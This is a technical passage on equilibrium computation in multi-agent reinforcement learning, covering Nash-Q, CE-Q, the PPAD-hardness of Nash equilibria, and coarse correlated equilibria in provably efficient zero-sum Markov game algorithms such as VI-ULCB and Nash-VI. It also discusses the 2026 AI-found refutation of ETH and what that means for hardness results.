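Step 2 calls the solver. In the two-step example of the gate and the arena, suppose both players have just chosen Go, the current estimate for that pair of actions is 0.2, and the tables for the arena are already correct. The arena is Shapley's game, whose Nash equilibrium has a payoff of 1/3, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting the new estimate is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1/3 \approx 0.213$. Further updates move the estimate towards 1/3. Staying gives 0.4, so the players will learn to stay.

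A general-sum stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. At the gate, if the arena is worth 1/2, one player's solver may return the equilibrium in which both go while the other's returns the one in which both stay. The player who goes then gets nothing. Hu and Wellman proved convergence only under strong assumptions. Either every stage game that comes up in learning must have an equilibrium that gives each player the highest payoff in their table, or every one must have an equilibrium at which neither player is ever hurt by the other's deviation. The updates must also always use equilibria of that kind. They tested the method on two small grid games whose stage games broke these conditions. It always converged in the first, which had unique equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three different sets of equilibrium values.

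Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's CE-Q (2003) replaced the Nash equilibrium in step 2 with a correlated equilibrium (CE). A linear program can find a CE, and its objective determines which one. Greenwald and Hall tried four rules: maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, maximise the lower payoff, maximise the higher payoff, or have each player choose the CE that maximises their own payoff. The last rule brings back the coordination problem, because the players may choose different equilibria.

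In Shapley's game, the first rule selects the six-cell distribution. The total payoff is 1 only if all the probability lies on the six cells where somebody wins. The CE inequalities require each cell in the cycle to be at least as likely as the next, so all six are equally likely. The arena's value is then 1/2 for each player, and the update at the gate gives 0.23 instead of 0.213. Further updates raise the estimate above 0.4, where going together also becomes an equilibrium.

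CE-Q was an early learning algorithm that replaced the Nash equilibrium with a weaker one, the correlated equilibrium. Greenwald and Hall reported convergence in their experiments but had no general proof. Their linear program is also large. With two players and 100 actions each, it has 19,800 inequalities, compared with 200 for a CCE. Seventeen years passed before anyone used a CCE in a learning algorithm with a proof that learning would succeed.

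### Why zero-sum stage games are easy

The linear program inside minimax-Q is much smaller. If $A_{ij}$ is the row player's payoff and $x$ the row player's mixed strategy, it maximises a number $v$ subject to

$$v \le \sum_i A_{ij}\, x_i \quad \text{for every column } j,$$

with $x$ a probability distribution. One inequality per column is enough because an opponent who knows $x$ can do no better than some fixed column. For 100 actions each, that makes 101 unknowns and 100 inequalities besides those that make $x$ a distribution. The column player has a similar program, and Roughgarden derives the min-max theorem from the fact that the two programs are duals, so their optimal values coincide.

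Zero-sum games also avoid Nash-Q's equilibrium selection problem. Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the row player the same expected payoff, so the update doesn't depend on which one the solver returns. Any optimal row strategy also forms an equilibrium with any optimal column strategy, so two players who solve the game separately cannot miscoordinate.

Neither property carries over to general-sum games, and the linear program doesn't either, because the Nash conditions no longer reduce to linear ones. This problem could arise in learning algorithms even when the underlying Markov game was zero-sum. VI-ULCB, an algorithm from 2020, had to find Nash equilibria of general-sum stage games because it kept separate upper and lower value bounds.

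The standard exact solver for two players is the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which Hu and Wellman used in their experiments. An action is settled if its player never uses it or if it is a best reply to the opponent's mixed strategy. In an equilibrium, all actions are settled. The algorithm starts from an artificial position where neither player uses any action, allows one chosen action to become unsettled, and moves through a sequence of positions in which every other action stays settled. Outside degenerate cases, there is only one way forward from each position, so the algorithm never revisits a position. It stops when the chosen action is settled again, at which point it has reached a Nash equilibrium.

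The path is often short in practice, but in 2004 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which it is exponentially long, whichever action the algorithm starts with. With $d$ actions per player, the number of steps grows at least as fast as $1.43^d$, so adding ten actions per player multiplies it by about 37.

### The end of the line

One algorithm fails on these games. To argue that every algorithm fails on some games, complexity theorists usually show that a problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Roughgarden explains why this approach doesn't suit Nash equilibria. Every game has one, and a proposed equilibrium is easy to check, so under standard assumptions finding one is easier than solving an NP-complete problem. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class called PPAD for problems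 of this type.

Its model problem is end-of-line, which concerns arrows between strings of $m$ bits. A circuit $S$ computes each string's successor, and a circuit $P$ computes its predecessor. An arrow leads from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. Each string therefore has at most one arrow out and one arrow in, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another string where a line starts or stops.

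Such a string must exist. The line that starts at all zeros and follows the arrows can't come back to a string it has already visited, because that string would then have two arrows in. Since there are finitely many strings, the line must end. With three bits there are only eight strings. With 100 bits there are about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$, and following a line through all of them at a billion strings per second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a general method that is much faster.

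PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into end-of-line in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a line of this kind. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if end-of-line can be translated into it in the same way, so an efficient method for that problem would give one for every problem in PPAD.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou found the reverse translation for games with more than two players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that two-player games, which had seemed more likely to be easy, are PPAD-complete as well. The known proofs turn the arrows into a continuous function $f$ that has fixed or nearly fixed points only near the end of a line. Then they build a game whose equilibria are fixed points of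 $f$. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, describes an easy-to-picture version of this last step. Alice's mixed strategy encodes one point and Bob's another. Alice wants her point to be close to Bob's, and Bob wants his to be close to $f$ of Alice's point. Both are satisfied only when the two points coincide at a fixed point of $f$.

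Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem also implies that, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no method can find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of every $n \times n$ game in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. MWU can find an ε-approximate CCE in time polynomial in both. The theorem concerns worst cases, and Chen, Deng and Teng caution that games need not be hard to solve in practice. But a learning algorithm's stage games come from its own estimates, so any guarantee for the algorithm has to cover whatever games those estimates produce.

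### Settling for a rough Nash equilibrium

If ε is a fixed number such as 0.1, there is a better method than following lines. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium simple enough to find by trying all candidates. The argument runs as follows, for payoffs between 0 and 1. Take an exact equilibrium $(x,y)$, draw $k$ rows at random from $x$ and $k$ columns from $y$, and have each player choose uniformly from the drawn list. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given row's payoff against the drawn columns differs from its payoff against $y$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$, and the same goes for columns. There are $2n$ rows and columns in all, so as soon as

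$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

some draw keeps every one of these differences within $\varepsilon/2$. Every row on the drawn list was a best reply to $y$, so it lost at most $\varepsilon/2$, while the best alternative gained at most $\varepsilon/2$. Nobody can gain more than ε by deviating.

The exact equilibrium isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tests every pair of lists. There are at most $n^{2k}$ pairs, which gives the running time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. This bound is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but only as fast as $\log n$. Even with 100 actions and ε = 0.1, the lists have 1,199 entries, and each player has more than $10^{150}$ different lists, ignoring order. MWU reaches a 0.1-approximate CCE of the same game in 231 rounds.

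Polynomial-time methods exist for larger errors. The best guarantee stood at about 1/3 for a long time, until Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered it to about 0.3095. For games that look the same to both players, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) lowers it to about 0.293. These guarantees are too weak for backward induction. With rewards between 0 and 1, the stage game has payoffs up to $H$ at the first of $H$ steps, up to $H-1$ at the second, and so on, so the bound on the total error is $0.3095 \times H(H+1)/2$. With six or more steps, this exceeds $H$, the most a player can earn in an episode.

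Rubinstein's theorem explains why smaller constants are so much harder. He proved that, if end-of-line needs nearly exponential time, then for some fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of an $n \times n$ game takes time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$. This almost matches the upper bound of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. His proof converts an end-of-line problem of size $n$ into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions per player. If the original problem takes about $2^n$ steps, then so does the game, and $2^n$ equals $N^{\log_2 N}$. Fitting the problem into so small a game was difficult because each action can hold only about $\sqrt{n}$ bits. Rubinstein had to design the function $f$ so that a player could compute any part of its output from a few parts of its input. He did this with error-correcting codes and probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can test by reading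 only a small part.

The same paper also proves, without any assumption, that in games with many players an algorithm that can only look up payoffs needs a number of lookups exponential in the number of players to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, for some fixed ε. MWU with sampled actions needs far fewer lookups to find an approximate CCE.

Two later papers extend Rubinstein's two-player bound under the same assumption. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), the bound holds for any fixed error below 1 if the game may have a larger but still fixed number of players. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) extends the bound to Markov games with discounted rewards and gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for them, so there is little room for improvement there either.

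### Learning a Nash equilibrium instead of solving for one

MWU reaches a CCE without solving any inequalities. Earlier work seemed to show that no learning rule could do the same for Nash equilibria in every game, but in 2026 Oliver Biggar, Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras pointed out that the proof relied on a degenerate game and a strong form of convergence. They described two families of learning dynamics that always converge to Nash equilibria in non-degenerate games.

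However, the players can't compute the next step of either family efficiently unless some complexity classes that researchers believe to be different turn out to be equal. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that if some dynamic always converged to Nash equilibria and each step took polynomial time, then PPAD problems would have polynomial-time algorithms. The conjecture is stronger than the earlier hardness results because it applies even if the dynamic takes exponentially many steps to converge. They proved a weaker version, that no such dynamic can have an efficiently computable measure of progress unless PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems solvable by following a continuous slope downhill. They also showed that one standard kind of proof can't settle the general conjecture.

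### The assumptions after October 2026

The hardness results rest on two assumptions. PPAD-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some PPAD problems have none. Rubinstein's two-player bound needs the stronger assumption that end-of-line takes nearly exponential time. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein named this assumption ETH for PPAD, after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) of Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. ETH is the assumption that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables and some constant $c > 0$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true-or-false assignment satisfies a list of three-part conditions.

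ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models, and Anthropic published its own soon after. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies have formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments in time

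$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ when the number of conditions is proportional to $n$. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The saving is real but extremely small. For a million variables, $\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ is about 4.5 and $\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 4.3, so the two nearly cancel. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions.

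PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on ETH, so the results of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and of Chen, Deng and Teng still hold. More generally, hardness results derived from a hypothesis can remain true even if the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Neither Fortnow nor Brunner and colleagues discuss ETH for PPAD, which is a more delicate case, but a standard encoding shows that the new algorithm solves end-of-line in less than exponential time in the number of gates. If the circuits have $n$ gates in total, testing whether a string is a solution takes two runs of each circuit. The encoding gives every gate in this test a variable and adds a few short conditions that force the variable to equal the gate's output. This produces a 3-SAT formula in which the number of variables is proportional to $n$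 and the satisfying assignments correspond to the solutions. The algorithm then finds a solution by fixing the string one bit at a time, checking at each step whether a solution remains with that bit set to 0.

This refutes ETH for PPAD only if the hypothesis requires strictly exponential time, as the version in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* does. In Rubinstein's version, the exponent can be smaller than $n$ by a power of $\log n$, and *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states the same allowance. The new algorithms save a factor smaller than $\log n$, which the $o(1)$ in Rubinstein's bound absorbs. His argument would fail only if somebody solved end-of-line in time $2^{n^c}$ for some $c$ below 1, and it is not known whether that is possible. Rubinstein thought in 2016 that a refutation was unlikely, because an algorithm that can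 only query the circuits, without looking inside them, provably needs exponential time, but the 3-SAT algorithm shows that looking inside can help.

Finer lower bounds for Nash equilibria need more than ETH for PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines it with a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. Together they imply that even a weak form of approximate equilibrium takes nearly exponential time to find in games where each of many players has two actions and interacts with at most three others. In October 2026, OpenAI posted a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, catalogued in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). If the theorem covers the form of the conjecture that these bounds use, ETH for PPAD is their only remaining unproved assumption. Some hardness results for CCEs also assume ETH for PPAD, including one in *On the Complexity of Computing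 Sparse Equilibria* (2023).

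## The 2020 substitution in zero-sum Markov games

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, once the values of later states are known, every stage game is zero-sum and a small linear program can solve it. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) gave the first algorithm that provably learns any such game from a limited number of episodes. The algorithm, VI-ULCB, learns by self-play, meaning that one program controls both players during training, but it has to find Nash equilibria of general-sum stage games. That problem is PPAD-complete, so VI-ULCB needs few episodes but may need an impractical amount of computation.

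Later in February 2020, Xie, Chen and colleagues showed in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* that a CCE of those stage games is enough to obtain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Markov game.

### Why the stage games stop being zero-sum

One player, the maximiser, receives the reward, and the other, the minimiser, loses the same amount. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, and nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance.

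A single agent in an unknown environment can explore by keeping an upper bound on the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest bound. Either the action is good, or the agent learns that the bound was too high. Two players in a zero-sum game need both upper and lower bounds on the maximiser's payoff. The maximiser uses the upper bounds to find actions that might give a high payoff, and the minimiser uses the lower bounds to find actions that might give a low one.

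Here is a one-step game with two actions each. Suppose the data so far have narrowed the payoffs to these ranges:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Down | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The players could try to solve two separate zero-sum games. The maximiser would use the top of each payoff range and choose Up, which guarantees 0.5. The minimiser would use the bottom of each range and choose Left, with which it seems to lose nothing. The upper bound at (Up, Left) is 0.5. But if the true payoff at (Down, Left) is 1, an opponent who knows that the minimiser plays Left will play Down and earn 1. Xie and colleagues therefore object to this shortcut because 0.5 is not an upper bound on how much the minimiser can lose by playing Left.

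Bai and Jin addressed this by choosing both players' strategies together. Their algorithm plays a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the maximiser's payoffs are the upper bounds and the minimiser's costs are the lower bounds. The two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero, so this game is general-sum. In the example, (Down, Left) is an equilibrium, with an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0. These bounds are wide but correct, and playing the equilibrium samples the cell that caused the problem.

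Suppose the players find that (Down, Left) does have a payoff of 1. In the new equilibrium, the maximiser plays Up with probability 2/3 and the minimiser plays Left with probability 1/2. The bounds narrow to 1/3 and 1/2. The players now reach (Up, Left), the last uncertain cell, a third of the time. If its payoff is 0.5, both bounds become 0.5, the value of the game.

Turn-based games avoid the difficulty because only one player acts in each state, so the solver only has to find a maximum or a minimum. VI-ULCB therefore runs in polynomial time on these games.

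### A lemma that almost applies

In a zero-sum normal-form game, anyone who has a CCE also has a Nash equilibrium. Let $A_{ij}$ be the payment from the minimiser to the maximiser, and let $\pi$ be an ε-approximate CCE with marginals $\mu$ and $\nu$ and average payment $v$. Neither player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action, so

$$\max_i \sum_j \nu_j A_{ij} - \varepsilon \;\le\; v \;\le\; \min_j \sum_i \mu_i A_{ij} + \varepsilon.$$

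The most anyone can earn against $\nu$ is therefore no more than 2ε above the least $\mu$ can earn. If the players play $\mu$ and $\nu$ independently, the average payment lies between those two numbers. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, so $(\mu, \nu)$ is a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, prove the exact case, where ε is zero.

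In rock-paper-scissors, a CCE can be strongly correlated and still have the Nash equilibrium as its marginals. Suppose a mediator picks a move uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. Every round is a draw, and a player who opts out also averages zero, so this is a CCE. Each player's marginal is uniform, which is the Nash strategy.

The lemma requires both players to use the same payoff table, but players who are exploring each use a different table of bounds. In the example above, (Down, Left) is a CCE of those two tables, but if the true payoff there is 1, the minimiser could reduce it to 0 by switching to Right.

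If the two tables differ by at most $\eta$ in every cell, any CCE of the pair is an $\eta$-approximate CCE of either table, and the lemma nearly applies. Bai and colleagues offer this as the intuition for why the substitution works. The bounds never become tight in every cell, though, because two sensible players have no reason to keep visiting cells that are bad for one of them. The proof therefore has to rely on the bounds being tight only in the cells that the players visit.

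### Why a CCE is enough

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state $s$ and pair of actions it computes

$$\overline{Q}_h(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \hat{P}_h \overline{V}_{h+1}(s,a,b) + \beta, \qquad \underline{Q}_h(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \hat{P}_h \underline{V}_{h+1}(s,a,b) - \beta,$$

and cuts the results off at $H$ and 0. Here $\hat{P}_h V$ is the average of $V$ over the next states seen so far after these actions, and $\beta$ is a bonus that covers the sampling error. The bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits.

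Next, the algorithm finds a CCE $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot \mid s)$ of the stage game in which the maximiser's payoffs are $\overline{Q}_h$ and the minimiser's costs are $\underline{Q}_h$. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be its marginals. The two bounds on the value of the state are averages over the same joint distribution:

$$\overline{V}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi_h}\, \overline{Q}_h(s,a,b), \qquad \underline{V}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi_h}\, \underline{Q}_h(s,a,b).$$

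Now write $V^{\dagger,\nu}_h$ for the value when the maximiser plays a best response to $\nu$ from step $h$ on, and $V^{\mu,\dagger}_h$ for the value when the minimiser plays a best response to $\mu$. The claim is that $\overline{V}_h \ge V^{\dagger,\nu}_h$ and $\underline{V}_h \le V^{\mu,\dagger}_h$ at every state and step. For the upper bound, the proof is

$$\begin{aligned}
\overline{V}_h(s) &= \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi_h}\, \overline{Q}_h(s,a,b) \\
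&\ge \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu_h}\, \overline{Q}_h(s,a',b) \\
&\ge \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu_h}\, Q^{\dagger,\nu}_h(s,a',b) \\
&= V^{\dagger,\nu}_h(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds by definition. The second follows from the CCE inequality for the maximiser, who can't gain by committing to a fixed action $a'$. The next step uses induction. If the upper bound holds at step $h+1$ and $\beta$ covers the sampling error, then $\overline{Q}_h$ is at least the true action value $Q^{\dagger,\nu}_h$ against $\nu$. The last line follows from the definition of a best response. The minimiser's inequality gives the lower bound in the same way.

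These lines don't require the players to randomise independently. The CCE inequality compares joint play with a deviation against the opponent's marginal, and a best response faces that same marginal. Bai and Jin used a Nash equilibrium, which satisfies the same inequality, but they didn't need its independence.

Subtracting one bound from the other at the first state $s_1$ gives

$$V^{\dagger,\nu}_1(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}_1(s_1) \;\le\; \overline{V}_1(s_1) - \underline{V}_1(s_1).$$

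The left side, known as the duality gap, is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from the marginal policies. If it is at most ε, the marginals are an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithm can compute the right side, so it always has a guarantee for the policies it has just produced.

The remaining task is to show that the right side shrinks. Both bounds average over the same joint distribution, so

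$$\overline{V}_h(s) - \underline{V}_h(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi_h}\left[ \hat{P}_h\big(\overline{V}_{h+1} - \underline{V}_{h+1}\big)(s,a,b) + 2\beta \right].$$

Applying this at every step shows that, apart from sampling noise, the gap at the start is at most twice the expected total bonus over an episode played according to $\pi$. A wide gap therefore means the players are about to visit poorly known cells, and visiting them reduces their bonuses.

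A counting argument turns this into a number of episodes. Suppose the bonus is $cH\sqrt{\iota/n}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. At one step, a cell with $N$ visits contributes at most $2\sqrt{N}$ to the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $S$ states and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, $K$ episodes spread over the $SAB$ cells contribute at most $2\sqrt{SABK}$. Over $H$ steps the bonuses add up to at most $2cH^2\sqrt{SABK\iota}$, so the average gap falls below ε after about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. VI-ULCB needs a bonus $\sqrt{S}$ times larger, because its bounds depend on the data used to test them, so it takes about $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

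While learning, the players must draw their actions jointly from $\pi$. If $\pi$ puts probability $1/A$ on each of $A$ matching pairs of actions, independent play from the marginals reaches each pair with probability only $1/A^2$, so the bounds tighten about $A$ times more slowly. Liu and colleagues note that executing such a policy takes cooperation. This is possible in self-play because one program controls both players. After learning, the players use only their marginal policies and no longer need to coordinate.

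### Other ways round the hard solver

Other algorithms avoid a general-sum Nash solver without using a CCE. VI-explore, from Bai and Jin's own paper, uses its early episodes only to explore and then solves the estimated game, whose stage games are zero-sum. It runs in polynomial time and needs $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $H$ more than VI-ULCB. VI-Zero, by Liu and colleagues, explores without using rewards, so it can use one set of about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to solve many games that have the same transitions but different rewards.

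The shortcut of solving two separate zero-sum games also works if the players explore with one pair of policies and output another. Let $\overline{V}$ and $\underline{V}$ be the values of the zero-sum games with tables $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$. To explore, the maximiser plays an optimal strategy for $\overline{Q}$, which guarantees an expected value of at least $\overline{V}$ in that table. The minimiser plays an optimal strategy for $\underline{Q}$, which guarantees an expected value of at most $\underline{V}$ in that table. The difference $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$ is then at most the average of $\overline{Q} - \underline{Q}$ over the cells they visit, so the gap closes as before. For the output, the players swap tables. The minimiser's optimal strategy for $\overline{Q}$ keeps the expected value in that table at or below $\overline{V}$, and the maximiser's optimal strategy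 for $\underline{Q}$ keeps the expected value in that table at or above $\underline{V}$.

In the example, the players explore with (Up, Left) and learn that cell's payoff, and then the minimiser can output Right. But exploring with Left could have lost it 1 against a good opponent. The CCE provides a guarantee for the policies used during learning, which VI-explore and VI-Zero do not. The marginals from every episode have a known duality gap, and the sum of these gaps grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

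When the program controls only the maximiser and faces an arbitrary opponent, Xie and colleagues need only upper bounds, so each stage game is zero-sum and the algorithm needs no CCE. General-sum stage games appear when one program explores for both players.

Players probably can't skip the stage games and efficiently run a no-regret rule on the whole Markov game. Bai and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time rule of this kind would also solve learning parity with noise in polynomial time, which researchers believed to be impossible. Their construction needs only two states and two actions per player. The opponent's actions depend on each other over many steps, and the learner can't exploit the pattern without decoding it.

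### When values jump

Xie and colleagues designed their algorithm, OMNI-VI, for games with too many states to list. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and actions, and fits the value bounds by least squares. In this setting, they found that a CCE is less stable than a zero-sum equilibrium.

Their counterexample can be read as two games, X and Y, in which each of two players can press a button that gives the other player 1. The player who presses also gains 0.01 in game X and loses 0.01 in game Y.

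| | Column presses | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row presses, game X | 1.01, 1.01 | 0.01, 1 |
| Row doesn't, game X | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |
| Row presses, game Y | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01, 1 |
| Row doesn't, game Y | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs of games X and Y differ by at most 0.02. In game X the only CCE is for both players to press, and each earns 1.01, while in game Y the only CCE is for neither to press, and each earns 0. The equilibrium of game X is still a 0.01-approximate CCE of game Y, because if both players press in game Y, each could gain only 0.01 by stopping. In general, if all payoffs in two games differ by at most $\delta$, a CCE of one is a $2\delta$-approximate CCE of the other.

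The jump in value complicates the error analysis. The algorithm fits $\overline{V}_{h+1}$ to the same episodes that shaped it, so standard error bounds for independent data don't apply. The usual remedy is to prove the error bound for a finite grid of possible value functions and then argue that the real one lies close to a grid point. A grid for the tables $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ is easy to build, but if a tiny change in the tables can move the CCE value by 1, the value function may be far from every point on the grid.

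Xie and colleagues moved the grid from the proof into the algorithm:

1. Round the fitted parameters of $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ to a fixed grid, so that no entry changes by more than $\delta$.
2. Compute a CCE of the rounded stage game.
3. Average the original, unrounded tables over that CCE to get $\overline{V}$ and $\underline{V}$.

The rounded tables come from a finite list, so the CCEs do too, and each value function lies within $\delta$ of one on a finite list. The policy is a $2\delta$-approximate CCE of the original stage game, so the bounds can be wrong by a small amount that accumulates over the steps. With $\delta = 1/(KH)$, the total error in the duality gap is at most $8/K$, or 0.0008 after 10,000 episodes. The algorithm rounds each parameter separately, so it never stores the grid, whose size is exponential in $d$.

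Xie and colleagues left open whether the rounding is necessary. The tabular case doesn't need it, because the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state and a value function is a list of $S$ numbers that a grid can cover directly. Large jumps in the CCE value also require $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ to be far apart. If they differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the value of any CCE is within $\eta$ of the zero-sum value, which changes by no more than the payoffs do.

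### Nash Q-learning and Nash-VI

Within a year, two tabular algorithms had used the same substitution with far fewer episodes. Nash Q-learning, by Bai and colleagues, modifies Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q. It keeps no estimate of the transition probabilities and changes one pair of entries after each move:

1. Start with $\overline{Q} = H$ and $\underline{Q} = 0$ everywhere, and a uniform joint policy.
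2. In state $s$ at step $h$, draw $(a,b)$ from $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot \mid s)$, then observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Let $t$ count the visits to this cell so far, and set $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ and $\beta_t = c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$.
4. Replace $\overline{Q}_h(s,a,b)$ by $(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline{Q}_h(s,a,b) + \alpha_t\,[\,r + \overline{V}_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,]$. Update $\underline{Q}_h(s,a,b)$ in the same way with $\underline{V}_{h+1}$ and $-\beta_t$.
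5. Compute a new CCE for state $s$ alone, average both tables over it to get $\overline{V}_h(s)$ and $\underline{V}_h(s)$, and move on to $s'$.

The step size $\alpha_t$ gives more weight to recent visits, because early updates used poor estimates of the values of later states. This weighting makes the average noisier and requires a larger bonus.

Turning the tables into a policy is harder than in the backward scheme. Each entry of $\overline{Q}_h$ mixes value bounds from many past episodes, in which the players used different policies, so the latest marginal policy has no guarantee against a best response. Bai and colleagues instead build a "certified policy". A player starts with the policy from a randomly chosen episode. After each move, the player samples one of the past visits to the same cell, with probability equal to its weight in the update rule, and continues with the policy from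 that episode. The certified policy has the guarantee, but the players must store policies from every episode, and their actions depend on the history of play.

Nash-VI, by Liu and colleagues, keeps an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities and recomputes everything before each episode:

1. For $h = H, \dots, 1$ and every cell with at least one visit, compute the ordinary bonus $\beta$ and an extra bonus $\gamma = (c/H)\,\hat{P}_h(\overline{V}_{h+1} - \underline{V}_{h+1})$. Set $\overline{Q}_h = \min\{r_h + \hat{P}_h\overline{V}_{h+1} + \gamma + \beta,\; H\}$ and $\underline{Q}_h = \max\{r_h + \hat{P}_h\underline{V}_{h+1} - \gamma - \beta,\; 0\}$.
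2. At every state, compute a CCE $\pi_h$ of the two tables and average both over it to get $\overline{V}_h$ and $\underline{V}_h$.
3. If $\overline{V}_1(s_1) - \underline{V}_1(s_1)$ is the smallest gap so far, save $\pi$.
4. Play one episode with $\pi$ and update the counts and $\hat{P}$.
5. After the last episode, output the two marginal policies of the saved $\pi$.

The extra bonus $\gamma$ accounts for most of the improvement over VI-ULCB. It is a small multiple of the gap between the bounds, and it covers the part of the sampling error that depends on that gap. The ordinary bonus can then be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$, which removes a factor of $S$ from the number of episodes. Adding $\gamma$ widens the gap by a factor of at most $1 + 2c/H$ per step, which compounds to at most the constant $e^{2c}$ over $H$ steps. Liu and colleagues also remove a factor of $H$ by basing $\beta$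 on the observed variance of the next state's value rather than its largest possible range.

The table gives the number of episodes needed for a duality gap of ε, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The comparison with the lower bound assumes 100 states, 10 steps and 10 actions per player.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Multiple of lower bound | Stage-game solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000 | general-sum Nash |
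| OMNI-VI, tabular case | $H^4S^3A^3B^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000,000,000 | CCE |
| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 500 | CCE |
| Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 | CCE |
| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | none |

OMNI-VI's bound is weak evidence about the substitution itself, because it grows with the cube of the number of features and a table is the worst case, with one feature per cell. Nash-VI's bound exceeds the lower bound only because it has $AB$ where the lower bound has $A+B$. Nash V-learning, also by Bai and colleagues, achieves $A+B$ but has a factor of $H^6$.

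Nash-VI's entry in the table holds only for small ε. The full guarantee has a second term, $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, which is larger than the term in the table when ε is above about $1/S$. With the numbers above and ε = 1, the second term is about a billion episodes, compared with ten million for the term in the table.

### A smaller memory

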